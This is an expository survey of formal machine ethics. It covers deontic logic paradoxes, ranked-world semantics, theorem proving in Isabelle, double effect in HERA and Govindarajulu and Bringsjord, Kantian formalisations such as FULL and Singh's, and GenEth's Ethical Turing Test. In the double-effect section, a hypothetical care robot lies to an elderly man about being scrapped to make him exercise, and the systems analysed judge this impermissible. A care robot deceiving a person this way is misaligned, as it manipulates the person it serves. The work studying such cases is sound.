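Dropping D removes the contradiction, but conflicting duties still make everything obligatory. Axiom K and the rule still allow separate duties to be combined, so O meet and O¬meet give O(meet ∧ ¬meet). Since an impossible sentence implies every sentence, every sentence then becomes obligatory. For example, a robot with two conflicting appointments would have a duty to run people over. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

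To prevent the explosion, a logician also has to stop duties from combining. One way is to count A as obligatory only if some single duty requires it. Meeting the friend and not meeting him are then both obligatory, but doing both at once is not. The logician can keep D in a weaker form, as the principle that nothing impossible is obligatory. But some useful inferences then fail. Suppose a nurse has a duty to visit or phone a patient, and a separate duty not to visit because of an infection. She clearly ought to phone, but neither duty requires this by itself.

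Another remedy uses two operators. The operator for prima facie duties doesn't obey D, because those duties can conflict, while the operator for duty proper does. This fits Ross's distinction, but something else has to determine the duty proper, such as the priorities in a default theory. Even a complete ranking of the norms may not be enough to determine it. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) discusses a soldier whose captain wants the heating on in winter, whose major wants the window shut, and whose colonel wants it open whenever the heating is on. Of three established procedures for applying the ranks, one requires the soldier to turn on the heating and keep the window shut, another requires turning on the heating and opening the window, and the third requires only keeping the window shut.

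### Duties that arise from a breach

The remaining remedy makes obligation depend on circumstances. Logicians developed it mainly for duties that arise when someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a person who breaks a promise and so ought to apologise. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are a problem for standard deontic logic. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (Libal and Pascucci, 2018) gives a version of his puzzle in which Jane ought to help her neighbours. If she helps, she ought to tell them she is coming. If she doesn't help, she ought not to tell them, and in fact she doesn't help.

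These statements seem compatible, and none follows from the others. A natural translation is:

```
1. O help
2. O(help → tell)
3. ¬help → O¬tell
4. ¬help
```

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(tell) by axiom K. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell), which contradicts O(tell) under axiom D. Changing line 3 to O(¬help → ¬tell) avoids the contradiction, but the new line already follows from line 1. Under line 1, Jane helps in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if she doesn't help" is true in all of them. O(¬help → tell) therefore follows from line 1 too.

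The difficulty is that standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and after a breach all the remaining worlds are unacceptable. In 1969, the philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking worlds from better to worse instead. O(B/A), read as "B is obligatory, given A", is true if the best A-worlds, meaning the best worlds in which A is true, are all B-worlds. An unconditional duty concerns the best worlds overall. This ranking fits Jane's case:

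| Rank | What Jane does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Helps and tells them |
| 2 | Helps without telling them |
| 3 | Neither helps nor tells them |
| 4 | Tells them but doesn't help |

She helps in the best world, at rank 1, so O help is true. That is also the best world in which she helps, and she tells there, so O(tell/help) is true. In the best world in which she doesn't help, at rank 3, she doesn't tell, so O(¬tell/¬help) is true. All three duties are compatible with her not helping, and not helping doesn't cancel her duty to help.

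But O tell is also true, because Jane tells her neighbours in the best world. The logic therefore cannot allow the step from "Jane doesn't help" and O(¬tell/¬help) to an unconditional O¬tell. A robot in her position has to work out what is obligatory given that it will not help, and someone has to decide which facts it may treat as settled, because if it could treat its own reluctance as settled, it could excuse itself from any duty.

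Libal and Pascucci instead distinguish ideal duties from actual ones. They apply this distinction to the rules of Porto's public transport company, under which passengers should have a ticket ready before boarding. For a passenger without one, having the ticket ready remains only an ideal duty, and the actual duty is to buy a ticket immediately after boarding and pay the exact amount.

Conditional duties don't represent every conflict. Suppose someone has made two equally serious promises and can keep only one. The best worlds where they keep the first promise tie with the best worlds where they keep the second, so they ought to keep one or the other, but neither promise is obligatory by itself. The ranking shows the result of weighing the duties but doesn't show that both promises were binding.

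### When an exception becomes a prohibition

Exceptions to general rules cause a different problem. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, responds to an objection by John Horty, who uses two rules of etiquette:

```
O¬fingers              don't eat with your fingers
O(fingers/asparagus)   if served asparagus, eat with your fingers
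```

In the best worlds overall, nobody eats with their fingers, but in the best worlds where asparagus is served, people do. If asparagus were served in one of the best worlds overall, that world would also be among the best where it is served, so people there would both eat with their fingers and not do so. Asparagus is therefore served in none of the best worlds, which implies that nobody ought to be served any. A kitchen robot that acted on this conclusion would refuse to serve it. In Ross's example, the same reasoning implies that there ought to be no accident, which is harmless only because accidents are bad anyway.

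Parent changes how the rules rank the worlds. A world doesn't count as violating a general rule if it complies with a more specific rule that overrides the general one. Eating asparagus by hand then ranks as high as eating other food with cutlery. A separate ranking represents how normal each world is, so being unusual doesn't make a world bad.

A specific rule overrides a general one when their conclusions conflict, the specific rule has the narrower condition, and that condition can be met without breaking the general rule. The last requirement distinguishes exceptions from duties that arise when a rule is broken. "If you kill, kill gently" does not suspend "do not kill", because meeting its condition already breaks that rule.

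Parent's system also lets general duties carry over to special cases by default. For example, a diner who should put a napkin on their lap should still do so when served asparagus. Hansson's semantics alone doesn't guarantee this, because the best worlds in which asparagus is served need not be among the best worlds overall.

### Properties of the ranking and laws of the logic

"Best" can mean maximal or optimal. A world is maximal if no available world is strictly better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every available world. The two can differ when some worlds are incomparable. If only two worlds are available and they are incomparable, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

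The logician Lennart Åqvist defined three systems of increasing strength, called E, F and G. System E places no conditions on the ranking. Xavier Parent later proved that it is sound and complete, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold under every ranking. Stronger systems correspond to rankings with particular properties. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, list these matches:

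| Property of the ranking | Law of obligation |
|---|---|
| Limitedness: if A is possible, some A-world is best | No possible circumstance makes both B and ¬B obligatory |
| Smoothness: every A-world is either best or worse than a best one | Fulfilling one duty doesn't change the others in the same circumstances |
| Interval order: worlds can tie because the difference between them is too small to notice | If "A or B" triggers a duty, then A or B triggers it alone |
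| Transitivity (with "maximal", also totality: any two worlds are comparable) | Doing something permissible doesn't change the duties in the same circumstances |

System F adds limitedness, which brings back a conditional version of axiom D. System G also adds the law about permissible actions. Totality alone adds no laws.

A care robot with three options shows why totality matters. It can help a patient now, help him later or leave him alone as he asked. Helping now is better than helping later, but suppose leaving him alone is incomparable with both. If "best" means "maximal", helping now and leaving him alone are both best, so the robot ought not to help later but may choose not to help now. Once it doesn't help now, only helping later and leaving him alone remain. Neither is better than the other, so helping later becomes permissible. The robot has lost its duty not to help later by doing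 something permissible. A designer who thinks this is wrong can avoid it by making all the options comparable.

### Turning a principle into a ranking

A principle over pairs of actions can sometimes supply the ranking, and this is simple when there are only two options. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) defines B as obligatory given A if "A and B" is preferable to "A and not B". When a patient has refused treatment and the health worker can only accept the refusal or try again, p(accept, try again) amounts to O(accept/refusal).

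With more than two options, a designer can treat each available action as a world and call one action better than another if the principle holds in that direction only. If there are finitely many actions and no strict cycle, every set of options has at least one best (maximal) action, and no action is both obligatory and forbidden. If the options form a strict cycle, none of them is best. "All the best actions are B" is then true for any B, since no best action exists to make it false, and deontic explosion returns. The method also fails if an action's score depends on the alternative it is compared with, as the beneficence score does in MedEthEx.

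Parent and Benzmüller work in the opposite direction, defining A as better than B if, given "A or B", A is permissible and B is forbidden. This turns any ranking into a two-place predicate. The predicate can become a threshold principle only if the ranking treats pairs of actions with the same duty differences alike and never counts a higher score against an action. The eldercare ranking that prioritized actions with non-negative immobility scores fails the first condition, because a one-point difference matters more when it separates a negative score from a non-negative one.

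If an action can turn out in several ways, this definition compares only the best outcomes. Overtaking on a blind bend gets everyone home sooner if nothing goes wrong, so it would count as better than waiting. To avoid this, each world has to represent an action with all its risks, not a single outcome.

### Running the logic in Isabelle

Few theorem provers work directly with deontic logics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for using general-purpose provers instead. It translates a deontic logic into higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as individuals. The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic.

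The translation treats a sentence as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. With v R x for "v is at least as good as x", two definitions capture conditional obligation:

```
best(A) = λv. A(v) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → v R x)
O(B/A)  = λw. ∀v (best(A)(v) → B(v))
```

The symbol λv introduces a function of v, ∀x means "for every x", and "best" means optimal. The embedding of system E takes about 30 lines of code. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

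LogiKEy has three layers: logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories written in those logics in the middle, and applications at the top. A designer can therefore change the logic and rerun the same norms. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) does this with formulas that language models write.

Isabelle includes two tools that can help check whether a set of norms is consistent. Sledgehammer sends a statement to several automatic provers, which look for a proof. Nitpick looks for a model, a small set of worlds in which all the given statements are true. The norms are consistent if Nitpick finds a model and inconsistent if a prover derives a contradiction from them. If both tools run out of time, the question remains open.

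Benzmüller and colleagues tested both tools on a problem in European data protection law with the same structure as Jane's:

- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep the data, because of an agreement with the customer.
- It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of the norms, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company ought to erase the data, ought not to erase it, and ought to kill Mary, another person named in the file. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the norms and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

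However, norms that have a model in system E can still conflict. E doesn't require limitedness, so two norms can demand B and ¬B in the same circumstances and still have a model in which no world is best and everything is obligatory. A designer who wants to detect such conflicts should add limitedness before running Nitpick. The data protection norms still have a model when limitedness is added. Keeping lawfully processed data can rank highest, followed by erasing lawfully processed data, erasing unlawfully processed data, and keeping unlawfully processed data.

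### The mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller used the same tools on a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In population A, everyone has a very good life. Population A+ contains the same people plus others whose lives are less good but still worth living. Population B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Three judgments seem plausible:

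- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- B is better than A+, because it has both a higher average and more equality.

If someone gives up the claim that A is better than B and repeats the steps with ever larger populations, they arrive at Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than A.

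Parent and Benzmüller wrote the three judgments as permissions and obligations, using their definition of "better", and tested them under different conditions on the ranking:

| Condition on the ranking | "Best" means optimal | "Best" means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
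| Transitivity | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Transitivity and totality | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Acyclicity excludes only cycles of strict betterness. Quasi-transitivity requires strict betterness to be transitive but not ties.

Anyone who accepts all three judgments can therefore give up transitivity and keep acyclicity. One suitable ranking has a single world for each population, with A better than B, B better than A+, and A and A+ equally good. Nothing is better than A, so A is still the best option among the three. Nitpick's own three-world model instead contains a world in which A and A+ are both true, because the formulas don't state that the populations exclude each other.

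Parent and Benzmüller's summary recommends quasi-transitivity as well, whichever meaning of "best" one chooses, but their own result for "maximal" contradicts this when there are finitely many worlds. The automatic provers confirmed that result for up to seven worlds, and a proof by hand covers the rest:

1. Since A+ is at least as good as A, some A+-world is maximal among the A-worlds and A+-worlds. Call it w.
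2. Since B is better than A+, some world x is better than w. It must be a B-world, because no A-world or A+-world is better than w.
3. Since A is better than B, no B-world is maximal among the A-worlds and B-worlds. Some world y in that group is therefore better than x.
4. By quasi-transitivity, y is also better than w, so y must be another B-world.
5. Step 3 now applies to y, and so on without end.

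The three judgments therefore require an infinite series of ever better B-worlds. If "best" means "optimal", a finite ranking can also satisfy the judgments, but only if some worlds are incomparable, because the two meanings of "best" coincide when every pair of worlds is comparable.

The judgments remain inconsistent even under an interval order, which allows for ties that don't carry over, as in Luce's coffee example. To explain the paradox, then, either transitivity must fail more seriously or one of the judgments must be wrong. Broome and Temkin would disagree about which, and the provers can't show which is right.

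### Consistent norms can still be wrong

The norm "kill Mary" is consistent by itself. Nitpick can satisfy it with a single world in which someone kills her. Adding norms about data protection wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they have nothing to do with Mary.

Benzmüller and colleagues report a computer-checked version of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. Theorem provers helped find and repair minor gaps in the argument. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades, and someone who rejects one of its premises can accept every step of the checked proof without accepting its conclusion.

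A designer can also test the norms against cases that an ethicist has already judged. For the patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, the designer can use the provers to check whether the norms imply the ethicist's verdict, that the health worker ought to accept his refusal. If the norms imply the opposite, the designer has to revise either the norms or the verdict, even if Nitpick has found a model showing that the norms are consistent.

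## Rules about causes, intentions and universal laws

A principle over duty differences must give the same verdict on any two pairs of actions with the same differences, whatever its thresholds or weights. This matters in two well-known dilemmas, which *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Many people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the man.

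Suppose an option scores −1 for each death on a duty to keep deaths low, and −1 on a duty not to kill if the agent causes a death. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man each score 4 higher than refraining on the first duty and 1 lower on the second, so no principle based only on these scores can favour diverting the trolley and oppose pushing the man.

What separates the cases is that the man on the bridge is a means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect. The obvious reply is to add a duty not to use a person as a means. Pushing scores −1 on it and the other options score 0:

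```
p(a1, a2) ← Δmeans ≥ 1
          ∨ (Δmeans ≥ 0 ∧ Δdeaths ≥ 1)
```

This principle prefers diverting to refraining, and refraining to pushing. People also consider using someone as a means morally relevant in other cases, so the new duty isn't ad hoc. But somebody has to work out how each harm contributes to the agent's goal before assigning the score, and the principle contains only the resulting −1, so a reader couldn't detect a mistake in that analysis. It is also unclear what would score −2. Logics of causes and intentions make the analysis explicit, and a designer could use their output as a duty score.

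### Double effect in a causal model

The doctrine of double effect comes from Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits an agent to cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, state the doctrine as five conditions that a program checks against a causal model. The model lists actions and consequences, gives each a utility, and records what the agent intends. Equations specify what each consequence depends on. One event causes another, written y ⇝ z, if both happen and z would not have happened without y:

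```
y ⇝ z   if   M, w ⊨ y ∧ z   and   M¬y, w ⊨ ¬z
```

"M, w ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in model M when the agent chooses option w. M¬y is M with y made false.

In one of their examples, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that its owners will send it to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it works:

```
false_belief := lie
motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
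healthy      := exercises
```

The false belief has utility −1 and Mr Smith's health has utility 5. The robot intends his health but not his false belief. In the table, I(c) means that the agent intends c, and u is utility.

| Condition | Formula | The lie |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | u(act) ≥ 0 | Met: the utility is 0 |
| The agent intends nothing bad | I(c) → u(c) ≥ 0, for every c | Met |
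| The agent intends something good | I(c) ∧ u(c) > 0, for some c | Met: his health |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | ¬(c ⇝ d ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(d) > 0), for every c and d | Not met: false_belief ⇝ healthy |
| The consequences are good overall | u(all consequences) > 0 | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 |

The lie is impermissible because Mr Smith would not become healthy without the false belief. Diverting the trolley passes the same test because the five would still be saved if the man on the side track survived, so his death is not a means to saving them.

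HERA also includes a utilitarian principle, which permits the lie. Lindner and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a robot can hesitate and ask a person when its principles give conflicting verdicts.

### Where the causal test goes wrong

HERA also gives a surprising verdict on an overloaded boat that will sink, drowning everyone on board, unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Its version of double effect permits this. He would die either way, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death, and none of the five conditions applies to his death. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, acknowledge the same problem in the case of someone who shoots a man already dying of poison.

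The verdict can also depend on how finely the modeller divides events. In the 2019 model of the footbridge case, a single fact records that the man is dead on the track. Without that fact the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means. If a modeller instead uses separate facts for his being on the track and his being dead, his death is no longer a means, because his body stops the trolley whether or not he dies. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The model would still forbid the push, but only because its designers made the moral judgment that pushing has a utility of −1 in itself.

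Small changes to the formulas can also change which actions are permitted. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later implementation of HERA in which anything that a bad consequence causes must also be bad. Read literally, this rule forbids diverting the trolley if the death on the side track leads to a newspaper article with utility 0.

Plans with several steps are harder to check. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the person could still see it with either source of light removed, although the light is a means to that goal. Lindner and colleagues therefore test whether removing any combination of a fact's occurrences from the plan would prevent the goal. They prove that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem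 in the worst case.

### Double effect with beliefs and intentions

HERA's modellers list the agent's intentions by hand. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) derives them in a logic that combines events in time with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. In the paper's trolley cases, two people are on the main track. The agent knows the situation, has an obligation to save both people and believes it has this obligation. A rule of the logic then yields the intention to save them.

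They test each action against the following conditions. Γ stands for all the background information, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

| Condition | Simplified formula | Divert | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(¬act) | Met | Met |
| F2: the net utility exceeds a threshold, here 0.5 | Γ ⊢ utility > 0.5 | Met | Met |
| F3a: the agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(good) | Met | Met |
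| F3b: the agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(bad) | Met | Met |
| F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(bad ▷ good) | Met | Not met |

The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is not a means. Diverting the trolley would save the two even if the man on the side track were not there, so harming him is not a means to saving them. In the bridge case the harm is a means, because nothing would stop the trolley without the man on the bridge.

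This test removes the person instead of the death, so dividing "dead on the track" into two facts makes no difference. The test is still crude, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. They also leave out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because that condition requires difficult reasoning about alternatives.

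Intentions can change a verdict even when behaviour is identical. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect. An inspector who cannot determine what a system intends therefore cannot verify that it complies.

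### Treating people as means and as ends

Immanuel Kant's second formulation of his moral law, the categorical imperative, forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen define this over causal models that also record whom each event affects:

- An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- On a narrow reading, it treats someone as a means if they are affected by something that helps bring about a goal.
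- On a broad reading, it treats someone as a means if any direct consequence affects them.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. A bystander may divert the trolley on the narrow reading of "treats as a means", but not on the broad reading, which includes the man on the side track because the action affects him. Saving him is not one of the bystander's goals, so he is not treated as an end.

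The rule can forbid an action that benefits everyone. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. Alice's happiness is a means but not a goal, so the action is impermissible until Bob also makes it a goal. If the duties concern only Alice's and Celia's happiness, giving the flowers dominates doing nothing, so no principle that respects dominance could prefer doing nothing. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the rule is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger, for instance, to have the driver's earnings among their goals.

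### Reasons that everyone could act on

Kant's first formulation tells people to act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that they could will as a universal law. Hooker and Kim turn this into a condition on action plans. A plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) means that agent a takes the reasons C as sufficient for doing A. It is generalisable only if:

```
◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )
```

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that the reasons could still hold and the action could still take place if everyone with those reasons acted on them.

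In their example, a shopper steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If every shopper with those reasons stole a watch, the shop would lock up its watches and install security systems. He could then no longer get away with it, so the plan fails.

A narrower description might let the plan pass. An ambulance driver uses the siren because heavy traffic would make him late for a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are in that position, so he could get away with it even if all of them did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that being on time is important. A plan based on that reason fails, because the city would crack down if every driver followed it.

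### The universal law in FULL

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Its maxims combine an action with a purpose. Karli wants to travel, and plans to get the money by promising to repay Jan without meaning to:

```
M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
```

To build the universal law, FULL replaces the agent and anyone named in the purpose with "every". It replaces anyone named only in the action with "some":

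```
UL(M) = ∀a1 ( Wills(a1, HasTravelMoney(a1))
              → ∃a2 Does(a1, falsePromise(a2)) )
```

Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The maxim is permissible exactly when Karli can will both this law and her own maxim without contradiction:

```
Perm(M)   if and only if   Γ, Wills(karli, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(karli, M) ⊬ ⊥
```

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Olson adds rules about rational agents. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it, and acting for a purpose implies that the action causes the purpose. Γ must also contain three facts:

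- **B1:** Someone else wants travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, she therefore wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
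3. By B2, she wills that her own promise will not cause her to have the money.
4. She also wills her maxim, so she wills that her promise *will* cause her to have the money.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

None of the three facts is a moral claim, but B3 is much too strong. Suppose we add to Γ the true statement that somebody once made a false promise to repay. B3 then implies that nobody now believes any such promise, and B2 implies that no promise brings in money. An *honest* promise to repay Jan therefore leads to the same contradiction, so FULL forbids it too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and proposes adding quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

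Olson also derives prohibitions on murdering a rival job candidate and on never helping anyone. If everyone who wanted the job murdered their rivals, murder would fail as a way to hold it securely. Never helping anyone leads to a different kind of contradiction, because everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, and people must be alive to will anything.

From this, Olson concludes that Karli must sometimes help others. But FULL defines an obligation by negating the action and keeping the purpose. Karli's purpose in never helping was leisure, so her obligation, read literally, is to help someone *in order to have leisure time*.

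Tests of this kind can also forbid harmless plans. A courier who sets off at six to have empty roads wrongs nobody. But if everyone who wanted empty roads set off at six, the roads would be full, so the plan defeats itself when universalised and the test forbids it.

### Singh's version in Isabelle

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) had already added the universal law to a deontic logic in Isabelle. Singh's maxims have the form "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An agent s wills a maxim by following it, so that C → A(s). The maxim is effective if the goal is achieved exactly when the agent wills it. Taken literally, this is too strict, since there is often more than one way to achieve a goal. Olson uses a statement about causes instead.

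A maxim is not universalisable if it would be ineffective when everyone willed it. The new axiom prohibits such maxims, provided they are well formed. Singh introduced that restriction after finding that the axiom was inconsistent without it. It is meant to exclude maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal:

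```
well_formed(C, A, G) s  =  ∀w ( ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) ) w
```

Singh reports proofs that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible, and that one may lie to a murderer who is hiding his intentions. The proof against lying relies on the assumption that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it. The prohibition doesn't cover jokes because a joke's goal doesn't require anyone to believe it.

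The formula for well-formedness doesn't express what Singh describes, however. The expression ¬(C → G) is true in a world only if C is true and G is false there. Since the formula applies to every world (∀w), it means the goal is never achieved and the agent never acts. The agent then never wills the maxim, so "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is true because the "if" part is false. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim.

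The printed proof about lying fits this diagnosis, because its steps cite neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust. If "permissible" excludes "prohibited", the assumptions of the proof about joking must contradict one another, and anything follows from a contradiction. Singh used Nitpick to show that the logic with the new axiom has a model, but this doesn't show that the assumptions added for each example are consistent with that logic. Requiring C → G and C → A(s) each to fail in *some* world would be closer to Singh's description, but someone would have to rerun the proofs.

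Singh also wrote eight tests, including whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the logic can prohibit natural acts such as killing. The deontic logic alone passes none, an earlier formalisation by the philosopher Moshe Kroy passes two, and Singh's passes all eight. Singh used the tests during development, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing new ones would be. None of the eight checks that a harmless maxim is permissible, though such a test could have exposed the fault.

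Singh includes circumstances in maxims, but Olson leaves them out because they let people tailor their maxims, as in Singh's example "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Leaving them out also ignores context that may matter. Hooker and Kim's generality requirement is a possible compromise, because it allows circumstances only if they are part of the agent's actual reasons.

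### When every option is forbidden

These rules classify actions as permissible or not, but they may leave a machine with no permissible option. Lindner and colleagues formalise a rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids any harm another available plan would have avoided. In both trolley cases, the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

Some of the systems compare actions, but only after excluding those that the absolute rules forbid. Lindner and Bentzen then choose an action whose goals benefit the most people, while Hooker and Kim maximise expected utility. Neither method helps if the rules forbid every action.

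Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, rank the principles themselves. Each applicable principle ranks the available options and permits only those at the top, so no single principle can forbid every option. The machine follows the highest-ranked applicable principle and pursues its ordinary goals among the options that principle permits. If several principles share the highest rank, an option must satisfy all of them. When no option does, the machine faces a true moral dilemma. Baum and colleagues leave this case open, but mention permitting any option that satisfies at least one of the tied principles as a possible resolution.

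Letting only the highest-ranked principle decide ignores useful information from the lower ones. Suppose a bystander can divert the trolley, push the man or do nothing. The higher principle forbids using a death as a means, and the lower one requires as few deaths as possible. The higher principle permits both diverting and doing nothing, so the machine may choose either, although the lower principle favours diverting. A designer can fix this by scoring an option 0 on a principle that permits it and −1 on one that forbids it, and giving the higher principle strict priority. Diverting then ranks first. If the higher principle forbade every option, each would score −1 on it, so the differences would be 0 and the lower principle would decide. This method turns absolute verdicts into duty scores in a comparative principle. However, it gives one forbidden killing the same score as a hundred, unless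 the principle also ranks the options it forbids.

Baum and colleagues' ranking also assumes that the machine knows all the relevant facts. In their example, a hospital robot must either answer a patient's request or recharge, but it doesn't know how urgent the request is, because patients who could label their own requests might call all of them urgent. They therefore multiply each principle's importance by the probability that it applies, add up the results for each option, and add the option's expected utility.

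Multiplying importance by probability brings back exchange rates. Suppose rescuing a patient has importance 100 and avoiding an empty battery has importance 5. If the chance of an emergency is 2% and the chance of an empty battery is 90%, rescue scores 2 and recharging scores 4.5, so the robot recharges if both options have equal expected utility. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could then guarantee that the robot always attempts a rescue. They recommend harder constraints for dangerous applications such as autonomous weapons.

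### How much moral intuition remains

Hooker and Kim say that their approach removes any reliance on moral intuitions and calls on human judgment only in matters of fact. Olson makes the weaker claim that FULL reduces the need for intuition but may not eliminate it. People still have to supply a good deal:

| System | What people supply |
|---|---|
| HERA | Causal equations, utilities, intentions, and the value of the act itself |
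| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | A description of events, utilities, prohibitions, and the obligation to save the people on the track |
| Hooker and Kim | The agent's reasons in their most general form, and what it is rational to believe |
| FULL | The maxim, facts about causes, and what willing requires |
| Singh | The maxim with its circumstances, definitions of acts such as lying, and background facts |

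The systems based on double effect depend on moral input, because someone has to decide which consequences are bad and how bad they are. The universal-law systems don't need utilities for their basic test, and they don't need an ethicist's verdict on each case.

But intuitions still guided their design. Singh and Olson both interpret Kant's law as forbidding maxims that would defeat their own purpose. An older interpretation forbids only maxims that would become impossible, and they reject it partly because it can't forbid killing, which remains possible however many people do it. The conviction that murder is wrong therefore helps select the principle, as an ethicist's verdicts do in GenEth, though GenEth uses far more verdicts.

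Intuition can also influence how the maxim is described. Olson points out that murdering Jan is also "destroying a collection of cells", and that FULL might permit it under that description. Hooker and Kim's requirement of generality helps only if someone can identify the agent's actual reasons.

In Olson's example of a surgeon, a rule against cutting people needs an exception for surgery. FULL doesn't, because cutting a willing patient would still save the patient's life if every surgeon did it. But FULL would also permit cutting an *unwilling* patient for the same reason, unless someone adds the fact that people would then avoid hospitals. Even with that fact, FULL would forbid forced surgery because it would be ineffective, whereas most people object to it because the patient refused.

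## Testing formal principles with experts, verification tools and language models

Ethicists can look for wrong verdicts from a formal principle by answering the same dilemmas themselves. A machine can still fail to follow a principle that gives the right verdicts, so verification tools can check what the machine does. Both tests assume that the formula expresses what its author meant, and language models now write some of these formulas.

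### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, people try to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted it to judge whether a machine deserves to be called ethical. In their Ethical Turing Test, the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers to a set of dilemmas match an ethicist's, though they don't specify how many.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from the four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Seventeen of the questions (about 60%) were cases that GenEth had trained on. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases and two new ones. In one new case, the driver is slightly over the speed limit. In the other, a bale of hay is ahead and the driver starts to brake, this time with no vehicle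 close behind.

Five ethicists took the test, one of whom was the project's own:

| | Answers that matched the system's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project's ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Outside ethicist A | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist B | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist C | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Outside ethicist D | 21 of 28 | 75% |
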